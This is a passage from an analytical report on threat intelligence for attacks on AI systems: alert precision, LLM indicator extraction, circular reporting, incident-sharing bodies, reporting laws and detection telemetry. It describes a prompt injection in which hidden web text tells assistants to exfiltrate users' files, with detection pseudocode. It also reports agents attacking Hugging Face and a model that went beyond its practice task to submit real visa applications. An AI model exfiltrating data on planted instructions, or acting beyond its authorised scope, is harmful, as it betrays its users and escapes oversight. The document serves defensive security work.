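Only nine of about 1,009 alerts, or 0.9%, are real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the company needs 84 hours of work a day, which is more than ten people can do in eight-hour shifts. If the company blocks every flagged prompt automatically, it avoids that work but rejects about 1,000 legitimate requests a day.

The rule's vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99.9% accurate, since it handles about 998,999 of the million prompts correctly. A rule that never raised an alert would score higher, at 99.999%. A buyer should therefore ask what share of alerts are real and what traffic the vendor used to measure that share.

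The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The rule catches every malicious prompt | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| The rule flags 0.01% of harmless prompts | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 of the million prompts are malicious | 900 | 999 | 47% |

Catching more attacks barely helps with the workload, but cutting false flags to a tenth helps a lot. For half the alerts to be real at the original attack rate, the rule could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 111,000. A rule can do well in a trial and badly in use because, as the last row shows, almost any rule will look precise on a test set in which half the prompts are malicious.

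Most companies do not know how many prompts per million are malicious, and the number probably differs greatly between an internal assistant and a public chatbot. A SOC can estimate it by having someone read a random sample of its prompts, but if only ten in a million are malicious, the sample would have to be very large to be likely to contain even one.

### How errors get into a feed

Someone has to produce every indicator in a feed, usually from logs in which the attacker's actions are mixed with normal activity. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues asked 18 practitioners at five organisations how they produce indicators (*A SoK for SoCs*, September 2026).

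Thirteen of the 18 practitioners said that noisy logs made it hard to extract the relevant events, and ten had difficulty matching what they saw to standard techniques such as those in ATT&CK. Most still used scripts (15) or worked by hand (13), and only three used language models. Fifteen thought AI could help filter the logs, but 16 doubted it would do so reliably. The practitioners chose their answers from a list, which may have prompted them to report difficulties they wouldn't have raised themselves. With only 18 people, the exact counts matter less than the fact that so many chose the same problems.

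Vasan and colleagues then gave both tasks to three language models. They ran malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records everything a program does, and had two analysts label the indicators in each recording. The final test used 45 recordings with 1,472 labelled indicators. The models had to pick out the files, settings and network addresses that belonged to the malware. For comparison, a simple rule selected everything the malware had created or modified.

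| Method | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1,472 | 2,115 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 1,107 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 1,109 | 0.71 |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 1,011 | 0.51 |

All three models had higher precision (the share of selected items that were correct) than the rule, but they found only 25% to 31% of the indicators. They tended to pick items that looked suspicious and miss ordinary-looking ones, such as files the malware had altered in a legitimate program's folder.

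Vasan and colleagues prefer precision because recipients often use indicators as blocklists. A harmless file on the list causes false alarms at every organisation that loads it, while a missing indicator means one lost chance of detection. That is a good argument for a shared feed, but a weaker one for an analyst investigating a break-in, who may prefer a long list with nothing missing. The F1 score, which gives equal weight to precision and to the share of indicators found, reverses the ranking, with the simple rule at 0.58 and the models between 0.37 and 0.39. The study reports F1 for matching techniques but not for extracting indicators.

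The models matched techniques much better than Sigma, a public library of detection rules, with F1 scores of 0.71 or 0.72 against Sigma's 0.16. Despite their similar scores, Claude Opus 4.8 found more of the 254 labelled techniques than GLM 5.2 (227 against 186), but it also named more that the evidence didn't support (161 against 74). An organisation that wants to know which techniques an attacker might have used would prefer Claude Opus 4.8, and one that publishes a feed would prefer GLM 5.2.

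All three models missed masquerading, in which malware poses as something legitimate, in recordings where the analysts had labelled it. The models seemed to have enough information about the techniques but had difficulty determining whether a particular recording contained evidence of one.

The models made a similar mistake when they converted finished findings into STIX. Every file was valid and contained all the supplied indicators and techniques, but the models added links between them that the findings didn't support. GLM 5.2 included 73 links, but only 38 were correct. A subscriber's software would accept the false links along with the true ones.

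All of this evidence came from conventional malware and intrusions. The tests included no prompt logs, poisoned datasets or hijacked agents, so they don't show how well a model would extract indicators from an attack on a chatbot. An analyst would probably find those indicators harder to extract, because there is less agreement on what to label.

### One claim on many pages

Circular reporting happens when a single claim seems well confirmed because many people have repeated it. For example, a security firm publishes a number, a news site reports it, and a second firm cites the news site. A reader who finds all three thinks that three organisations agree. The same can happen inside feeds. Li and colleagues removed sources they had collected directly and then found again inside a paid service that combines feeds. They also warn that combining feeds can erase the record of who collected an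 indicator and how.

The count of 500 attacks that Krawczyk and colleagues take from a 2025 preprint by Olutimehin and colleagues shows how hard such claims can be to trace. They attribute it to a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset" and divide it into 53.6% against models, 35.2% against data and 11.2% against deployment. These percentages of 500 are exactly 268, 176 and 56 attacks, so the total is unlikely to be a misprint.

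But ATLAS doesn't contain 500 attacks. In February 2026, after the preprint, it had only 42 case studies, including exercises, according to *MITRE ATLAS*. The case numbers are similarly low. A data poisoning case from Trend Micro, for example, was numbered AML.CS0028. Counting techniques as attacks wouldn't give 500 either, because the February release has only 230 tactics, techniques, sub-techniques, mitigations and case studies combined.

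The categories don't fit well either, because the platform and maturity labels in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file, don't divide attacks into those on models, data and deployment. Someone may have compiled a separate dataset and put ATLAS's name on it, which would explain both the total and the categories. This is a guess, since the dataset's origin is unconfirmed.

Krawczyk and colleagues add that such numbers leave out the many attacks that go unreported. Underreporting is a real problem, but here the caveat makes an unsupported total look like a cautious minimum. Anyone who cites both the review and the preprint will seem to have two sources for the total.

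Tidjon and Khomh (2022) name the sources of their 89 attack scenarios, so their count is easier to believe than the figure of 500, but it doesn't confirm that figure. The two counts share a source if the larger dataset comes from ATLAS. Otherwise, readers can't tell what they have in common.

To check a claim like this, an analyst can follow the citations back to someone who describes making an observation. Dates help, since a copy can't be older than the original. If two reports give the same wrong version number or the same odd spelling, one probably copied the other. An analyst who can't find the original observation should count all the repetitions as one source.

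### Grading the source and the claim

Military intelligence services have used the Admiralty scale for decades. It gives each report a letter for the source's record and access to the facts, and a number for how well the claim fits other evidence.

| Source | Meaning | Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
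| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability can't be judged | 6 | Truth can't be judged |

F and 6 are common grades for new sources and aren't the worst ones. Grading is also subjective, so two careful analysts could differ by a step on any of the examples below.

Cohen and Fogel's vendor blog post on Operation Bizarre Bazaar needs a separate grade for each claim, because a single grade would lead a SOC to trust one claim too much or another too little. Their company records attacks on its own decoys but sells protection against them, so C seems fair for the source. The claim that the decoys received thousands of sessions gets C2 because it is probably true, given that GreyNoise saw similar traffic. It falls short of C1 because both companies may have recorded the same attackers. The claim that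 the scanners and the resale site belong to one operation gets C3, since it rests largely on timing.

CISA's KEV entry for the LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-42271 states only that someone has exploited the flaw. CISA requires reliable evidence for every listing, so many SOCs would give the entry an A for reliability, though one that dislikes unpublished evidence might prefer a B. In June 2026 the claim merited a 2 for credibility, because no other source had described the attacks. After Wiz published recordings from its decoys in August, the grade could rise to A1. The grade doesn't cover questions the entry leaves open, such as who the attackers were.

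Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 is a provider report, and Anthropic can directly observe activity on its own service. B2 is reasonable for the claim that the accounts used Claude Code in attempted break-ins. The claim that the group worked for the Chinese state is closer to B6, because Anthropic published no indicators that outsiders could compare with other evidence. Anthropic's stated "high confidence" doesn't change that number, because the grade should describe how sure the recipient has reason to be.

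Circular reporting undermines the top grade most, because a 1 requires independent confirmation and repeated claims can look independent. The letter should rate whoever made the observation, even when a respectable publication repeats it. The claim that ATLAS recorded 500 attacks would get an F because the origin of the dataset is unknown, and a 5 because the catalogue's contents contradict the claim.

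## Why attacks on AI go unreported, and who is trying to share them

Researchers have very few confirmed attacks on AI systems to test threat intelligence feeds against. Attackers may not have carried out many, but an attack goes unreported if the victim kept no record of it, mistook it for something else, or decided not to tell anyone. These causes need different remedies. For example, a law that protects companies when they share intelligence doesn't help a company that never logged its chatbot's prompts.

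### What a small number of reports can mean

The number of reports depends on all four causes at once:

reports = organisations attacked × share that logged it × share of those that recognised it × share of those that reported it

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 companies that run chatbots.

| | If attacks are rare | If attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 10 | 400 |
| Logged the attack | 10 (all) | 100 (a quarter) |
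| Recognised it | 10 (all) | 20 (a fifth) |
| Reported it | 5 (half) | 5 (a quarter) |

The public sees five reports in either case, so finding out which column is closer to the truth requires evidence about the steps in between.

The best evidence that attacks are rare comes from people who looked for them. GreyNoise's decoy MCP servers attracted no MCP-specific attacks in 2025, and most of the injected prompts Google found on the web were harmless. Rarity is a less convincing explanation for the lack of reports about stolen model access, because several companies have recorded attempts to steal it.

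Many organisations would also probably have no record of an attack. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, NIST warned in its workshop report that the usual monitoring of networks, computers and logins may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. This is expert opinion rather than a count of missed attacks, but it matches what CyberDefenders and Sophos have suggested about prompt logs.

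Sometimes the record exists but another company has it. A bank might buy an assistant from a reseller, which runs it on a cloud service and gets the model from a third company. If an attacker hijacks the assistant, the bank may have to ask all three for logs. The workshop's participants wanted contracts to specify who must notify whom and who must preserve evidence. NIST plans to consider changes to its guide on logging and its 2016 guide on sharing threat intelligence, by Johnson and colleagues.

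Analysts can miss an attack even with good logs. A model can respond differently under similar conditions, so an analyst who retries a suspicious prompt may get a harmless answer and close the case. OpenAI had records of its agents attacking Hugging Face but didn't find out that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed similar breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

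A late disclosure doesn't prove that a company was hiding something. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic disclosed this in October, after reporting it to the government itself. Without knowing when Anthropic's staff first noticed, an outsider can't tell how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was a decision to wait. (Nobody had attacked the model, but a company faces much the same choice about disclosure when someone has.)

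Organisations often investigate AI security incidents internally and keep the findings to themselves, according to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Several experts in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) adds that GAO's experts considered uncertainty about liability a main reason companies are reluctant to share. But GAO mostly studied how attackers and defenders use AI, so its findings apply only indirectly to a company whose own chatbot has been attacked.

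Such a company has further reasons to keep quiet. Its evidence may consist of customers' conversations, which are much harder to strip of private information than a list of IP addresses. And a company that sells an AI product has more to lose from admitting that a stranger's email could control the product than from admitting that someone stole a password.

### Two surveys that disagree

Surveys could in principle separate these causes, but two from 2025 produced very different results. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 13% of organisations reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and another 8% didn't know whether they'd had one. In HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape Report 2025*, about three-quarters of respondents said their organisation had experienced an AI breach in the previous year.

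IBM's figure is lower than HiddenLayer's, even though IBM studied only organisations that had already suffered a data breach. The most likely explanation is that respondents understood "AI breach" differently. An employee pasting confidential data into a public chatbot, which involves no attack, might count in one survey but not the other. HiddenLayer also has an interest in a high number because it sells protection for AI systems.

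Nearly half of HiddenLayer's respondents said their organisation had chosen not to report an AI-related incident because it feared for its reputation. This is the most direct evidence that organisations withhold reports, and respondents had little reason to invent an embarrassing answer. But the survey result has the same definition problem, so it can't be used to estimate how many attacks on AI systems are missing from public records.

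### The sharing bodies

MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024. Anyone can submit an incident through a website, and MITRE considers submitting organisations for membership of the group that receives the anonymised reports. The records use a format based on STIX, which should make them easier for a SOC to load than a news story. Anonymity again makes it hard to tell independent reports from repeats.

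The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with industry and other governments, published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It contains checklists of what to send CISA about an incident or a vulnerability in an AI system and explains the legal protections for sharing that information. The checklists are useful to a SOC during an incident, but the playbook isn't a source of intelligence about attacks.

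The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Such an agreement could help against groups like UNC5673, which pooled accounts from several providers. A hospital's SOC can't join, and it benefits only if the members publish what they learn or improve their models.

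The newest proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance announced on 4 August 2026. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations. Under the draft principles, companies would report incidents and near misses confidentially, SAFE would promptly notify affected organisations, and no single vendor could control its findings. SAFE might also publish detection rules and machine-readable policies.

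Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses, in which an agent tests a boundary and fails, never make the news, although the same behaviour could succeed elsewhere. He added that when an agent uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be no vulnerability to give a CVE number and no patch to issue. SAFE could fill that gap in the CVE system. However, NVIDIA's announcement emphasises incidents involving agents, so an exchange built on these lines might collect more cases of agents misbehaving unprompted than of outsiders attacking them. A SOC would need a field that separates the two.

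| Body | Who can take part | What they share | Protection | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can submit; members receive | AI incidents | Anonymised reports | Records for members |
| JCDC | CISA's partners; others can also report voluntarily | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | The 2015 information-sharing law | A public playbook |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies that develop advanced models | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities | An agreement between members | Mainly for members |
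| SAFE | Not settled | Incidents and near misses | Confidential reporting, in the draft | A draft proposal |

A SOC that needs attack data now will get little from any of these sharing efforts. MITRE's initiative is the closest fit for an ordinary company because it accepts reports from anyone and already has a suitable format. Its value depends on how many victims submit detailed reports, which outsiders can't tell from the website.

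### The AI-ISAC and its namesake

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects threat intelligence from organisations in one industry, such as banks or water companies, and passes it on to the others. In July 2025, the Trump administration ordered the creation of an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security as part of its AI Action Plan. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies could use it to exchange reports of phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models, so it would cover both misuse of AI and attacks on it.

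By February 2026, officials were still discussing a draft plan for a government AI information-sharing centre. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that Nick Andersen of CISA called it a "pre-decisional memo" and gave no launch date. He wanted to avoid duplicating private groups' work, and to involve companies enough that they wouldn't set up a parallel group later. The centre doesn't appear to have opened since.

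A private organisation had already taken the name AI-ISAC in October 2025. It isn't the centre that the White House ordered, so a company that sends it a confidential report shouldn't assume that CISA has received the report. A threat feed labelled "AI-ISAC" may also look like a government source, so an analyst should check who runs it before grading it on the Admiralty scale.

Responsibility within the government has since become less clear. In October 2026, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, put Emil Michael of the Department of War in charge of designing a way for AI developers to report incidents to federal officials. CISA isn't a member, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who think the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without it. CISA still has a role, since it helped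 NIST and the National Security Agency write voluntary advice on incidents that month.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is a US government clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models have found, not for attacks on AI. The White House set it up under an executive order of June 2026, and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it. It is meant to cope with the number of flaws that advanced models can now find, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

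Suppose two companies use AI models to search the same program for flaws, and each reports one. Gold Eagle checks whether the flaws are real and whether they are the same, then passes the result to the program's maker through VINCE, the platform CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure. It also helps set priorities and get the patch to the organisations that need it. Participation is voluntary.

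The program could be Langflow or LiteLLM, in which case Gold Eagle protects an AI system, but it could equally be a web browser. A company whose assistant followed instructions planted in an email has little to send to Gold Eagle unless the attack exposed a flaw in a particular product. Gold Eagle may still change a SOC's work more than any of the sharing bodies do, because when flaws are confirmed faster, the SOC has more patches to install.

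### What the 2015 Act protects

Much of this sharing relies on the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA. The Act protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government or each other. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its main protections:

- Companies don't break antitrust law by exchanging this information with competitors.
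- They aren't liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes, or for disclosing personal information related to a threat.
- Members of the public can't obtain the shared information through freedom of information laws.
- Sharing doesn't waive legal privilege or the protection of trade secrets.
- Federal agencies can use what they receive only for cybersecurity purposes.

Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) stresses that the Act also overrides conflicting state laws, which matters to a company with customers in all 50 states.

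The protection covers sharing and monitoring, but not the breach itself. If a bank's chatbot sends a customer's records to a thief, the bank can give CISA the injected prompt without being sued for sharing it, but the customer can still sue over the leak. The bank also has to remove personal information it knows isn't directly related to the threat from what it shares, which takes longer for a chat log than for a list of file hashes.

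The Act predates language models and doesn't mention AI. Its definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, so an injection that gets past a prompt filter probably qualifies. It is less clear whether the Act covers a transcript of an agent that broke its instructions when no attacker was involved. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO reported that the law's age makes it difficult to report AI-specific threats.

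The law's future was unsettled in early December 2026. Its original term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since kept it going with short extensions.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Extended |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Extended |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended by a temporary funding law |

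Wiley Rein describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry date, so it should cover information shared during both lapses. Bureaucracy Times, citing CISA guidance, lists both lapses as gaps in protection. A company that shared sensitive information in October 2025 has reason to ask its lawyers which reading is right.

The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* notes that Section 1706 of the bill would also define AI in the law and update the sharing procedures. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a package that might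 include the defence bill. According to Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, negotiators hadn't finished the text. At that point, the Act's current extension had eight days left.

It is hard to say how much another lapse would matter. Thirty-five business associations told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty, and industry groups said in an earlier letter, quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), that Gold Eagle was "fundamentally at risk" without it. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange intelligence, said in October that he hadn't seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. His members share intelligence as part of their business and have contracts for it. A manufacturer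 deciding whether to report its first prompt injection may be more cautious, and his figures wouldn't show an attack it chose not to report.

### Reports that companies must file

Some laws require reports, but under most of them the reports go to a regulator. The table includes the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a US law that isn't specific to AI. CISA sent its final rule for CIRCIA to the White House for review in October 2026, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

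| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems, once they apply | The system's provider | At most 15 days, less for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authorities |
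| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | The state |
| CIRCIA, once the rule takes effect | Most larger companies in 16 critical sectors | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA |

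The AI laws focus on harm rather than attackers' methods. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers outcomes such as death, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A thief who copied the weights and sold them to a competitor wouldn't trigger that part of the law, although other developers would want to know how the thief got in. California's reports are also exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries.

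CIRCIA is more likely to help a SOC because it applies to the companies that suffer attacks as well as to AI developers, and because CISA already turns reports of attacks into public warnings. If an injected prompt made a hospital's assistant email out thousands of patient records, the hospital would probably have to report it as a substantial loss of confidentiality. It wouldn't have to report a failed injection, so CIRCIA reports would leave out the near misses that SAFE is meant to collect.

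Most SOCs will write reports under these laws rather than read them. CIRCIA gives a company 72 hours to report an incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred, which leaves little time to ask a reseller, a cloud company and a model provider for logs.

### Whether to make sharing compulsory

The first argument for making companies report attacks is that they have little incentive to do so voluntarily. A company that reports an attack bears the burden, while the benefit goes mostly to others, including its competitors. If each company waits for the others to report, none of them learns from the rest. The late disclosures of 2026 suggest that goodwill alone doesn't produce prompt reports. Hoefer argues that governments and companies will deal with AI harms more easily if they all work from the same factual record, which is hard to build if each company chooses which facts to contribute.

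Opponents can point out that a duty to report known incidents gives companies a reason not to look for them, since a company that keeps no prompt logs has nothing to report. Companies with careful analysts would have to disclose every incident those analysts find. Lawyers may also cut each report to the legal minimum, leaving out the prompt and server address. The regulator may lack both the staff and the authority to turn the reports into something useful within days.

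In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In November it turned to leniency, asking agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. This account comes from an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, as summarised in Arabic in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes the same policy as relief for companies that had reasonable defences but were overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks.

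Leniency removes one reason for companies to hide attacks, but if it doesn't depend on how well they protected their systems, it also weakens their incentive to protect them. A law could encourage reporting without excusing poor security. Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, a board at CISA would investigate major incidents and publish lessons. Its findings could not be used to hold anyone liable, but courts and regulators could still act on other evidence. Investigations like this are slow and would cover only a few large cases, so they are better suited to finding the causes of incidents than to producing lists of addresses to block.

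A reporting duty would help SOCs most if it were limited to technical details. A victim could send CISA the malicious file's hash, the attacker's server address or the page that carried an injection within a few days, and explain later who was at fault. CISA could then share the indicators without naming the victim. Companies without logs would still have nothing to report, so lawmakers would first have to require logging, at least for assistants that can read confidential data and send it out.

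## From a report to a tested detection rule

Suppose a security firm reports that web pages contain hidden instructions for AI assistants to send their users' files to an outside address. A bank's SOC has to find out whether this could happen at the bank and, if so, write a rule to detect it. An analyst checks that the report concerns a system the bank runs, grades the claim, extracts the useful details, finds the telemetry, writes the rule, tests it, deploys it and sets a date to review it. SOCs have long followed these steps for ordinary malware, but they may not know which AI assistants their organisation runs or have any record of what those assistants read.

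### The inventory comes first

The bank can't tell whether the report matters until it knows which of its AI systems can both read outside content and send data out. An analyst with an up-to-date inventory can identify those systems in minutes.

| System | Outside content it reads | Ways it can send data | Could the attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Customers' messages | None | No |
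| Employees' research assistant | Web pages and email | Email and a file-sharing service | Yes |
| Coding agents on developers' laptops | Web pages and public code | Almost anything the developer can use | Yes |

The inventory should include each agent's tools, permissions, accounts and configuration files as well as model names. Google Cloud describes instruction files that influence which tools a coding agent uses, which files it trusts and what it does without asking. Other files define the agent's permissions and the outside services it connects to. Developers reuse instruction files across projects and may never read them, so an agent's behaviour can change without the IT department's approval.

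Checking relevance first also helps analysts avoid reports that aren't about attacks. Of 56 briefs under the "Ai" tag in the threat feed CraftedSignal, 22 announce CrowdStrike products or services, often the same ones. Each of the 22 comes with two or three detection rules.

### Grading the claim and taking it apart

The firm claims that the pages contain hidden text and that assistants obey it, and each claim needs its own grade on the Admiralty scale. C2 is reasonable for the claim that the text exists, because the firm names the pages and shows their source code. The claim that assistants obey it gets C6, because the firm names no victim. Google's web scan found few injections aimed at stealing data, which suggests that such attacks are uncommon.

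The bank goes ahead because its research assistant can open confidential folders, and a single successful attack would be expensive. Because of the low grade, the SOC writes a rule and searches old logs but doesn't switch the assistant off.

The analyst then separates the observables from the behaviour. The observables are the pages' web addresses, the hidden sentence and the address meant to receive the files. The behaviour is a sequence in which an assistant reads an outside page, opens a file and sends it somewhere. The analyst also notes when the firm last saw the pages.

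### The records that a rule can search

Each kind of record answers a different question about the attack, and most have a common gap.

| Record | Question it answers | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What did the employee ask for, and what did the assistant reply? | Logging is off by default |
| Retrieved content | Did the hidden text reach the model? | The log has a document's ID but not its text |
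| Tool calls | Which file did the assistant open, and where did it send it? | The log has the tool's name but not the details |
| Agent identity | Which agent acted, and for whom? | The agent uses the employee's own login |
| Cloud audit logs | Did anyone change the model's settings or safeguards? | They may not contain the conversation |
| Network egress (outbound traffic) | Did data leave? | A hosted assistant sends it from the vendor's network |

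In this attack, the malicious text arrives with the web page, not in the employee's messages, so a SOC that logs only those messages would have nothing for a detection rule to match. An analyst who opens the page in a browser might not see the text either.

Even companies that keep good logs can have trouble identifying which agent acted. According to CraftedSignal's summary of a CrowdStrike post, common login tokens have no standard way to show which copy of an agent acted, which user it acted for, and how the two are connected. If the research assistant emails the file from an employee's mailbox, the bank's mail log may show the employee as the sender.

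### OpenTelemetry's names for AI activity

OpenTelemetry is an open-source framework for collecting telemetry from software. It records a request as a trace made up of timed steps called spans. If the hidden text fooled the research assistant, the trace would include separate spans for the agent, the tool that fetched the page and the tool that sent the email.

A detection rule written for one application will work on another only if both use the same names for the details in each span. OpenTelemetry publishes a common set of names, which it calls semantic conventions. The table combines fields from its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as of April 2026.

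| Field | What it would contain in this attack | When applications should record it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | The research assistant's identifier | If applicable |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The employee's session | When available |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The web or email tool | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | The recipient and the file | Only if the operator opts in |
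| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The page's text | Only if the operator opts in |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | Everything in the chat history sent to the model | Only if the operator opts in |

With the default settings, the SOC would learn that the assistant used its web tool and then its email tool, but not what the page contained or who received the email. Searches of a company's own document store have a similar gap, because the conventions call for recording at least each document's ID and relevance score, but not its text.

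These conventions are unfinished, although the rest of OpenTelemetry is mature. CNCF's press release *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) presented the framework as ready for widespread production use in May 2026. A month later, the project moved the AI conventions into a separate repository so that they could change at their own pace, according to the monitoring company Datadog (2026). The old web page now contains only a notice of the move (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository still had "Development" status and no official release by 21 August.

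OpenTelemetry's field names have already changed several times. Greptime (2026), which makes a telemetry database, lists the changes by version. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and 1.40 added a span for document retrieval. OpenTelemetry also told the makers of existing integrations to keep the old field names by default, so two applications at the same bank can both follow the conventions and still use different fields.

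A detection rule that searches for the wrong field name never matches, and it produces no error. Anhaia's *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026* describes a dashboard that lost 40% of its spans because one library recorded the model's name as `llm.model_name` instead of `gen_ai.request.model`. The figure is one developer's illustration, and the share would differ elsewhere. The problem is worse for a SOC than for someone watching a dashboard, because a rule that fails this way looks the same as a rule with nothing to detect. The bank can convert old names to new ones as the records arrive, and it should check separately that each application's records do arrive.

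New applications may have no usable records at first. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding telemetry to each new AI framework takes a lot of engineering time. OpenTelemetry is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Until that works, a bank that wants to monitor a new assistant should make logging a condition of buying it.

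### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

OpenTelemetry has good reasons for leaving prompts out. Its conventions describe instructions, messages and outputs as sensitive and often large, and cite storage costs, regulation and the need to limit who can read them. A bank's employees might paste a customer's medical explanation for a missed payment, or ask for help with a complaint about their manager. A prompt log would also be valuable to a thief because it holds secrets from many departments in one place.

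Under the conventions, an application records no content by default. It can instead put the content directly in the spans, which OpenTelemetry says best suits test systems or storage that already meets privacy rules, or store the content elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, because the operator can then set separate access rules. The bank's engineers could then use the traces to fix a slow assistant, while only analysts working on a case could open the conversations.

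Separate storage can also preserve content that sampling would discard. Engineering teams often keep only a fraction of their traces to save money, which works for measuring speed but could discard the one session in which a file was stolen. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, a function for storing content elsewhere should run whether or not the trace is part of the sample.

Deciding how long to keep the content is harder. Suppose the bank deletes conversations after 30 days but keeps tool names and destinations for a year. If the security firm publishes its report six weeks after an attack, the analyst can no longer search for the hidden sentence but can still check whether any assistant sent data to the reported address, which may matter more. This seems a reasonable compromise for many organisations, provided they opt in to recording destinations.

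### Three rules for one attack

The first rule matches the exact text in the report. The words in capitals are placeholders for details the analyst would copy from the report.

```
RULE 1: EXACT TEXT
for each page, email or document an assistant reads:
    text = its full content, in lower case
    alert if text contains REPORTED SENTENCE
          or text contains REPORTED ADDRESS
```

The second looks for text with a similar meaning. It splits each page into passages, because one hidden sentence would barely change the similarity score of a long page. Like a NOVA rule, it uses a test that needs little compute to decide when to run one that needs more. The threshold of 0.75 is only a starting point.

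```
RULE 2: SIMILAR MEANING
for each passage an assistant reads from outside the bank:
    score = similarity between the passage and
            "tells an AI assistant to send files to someone"
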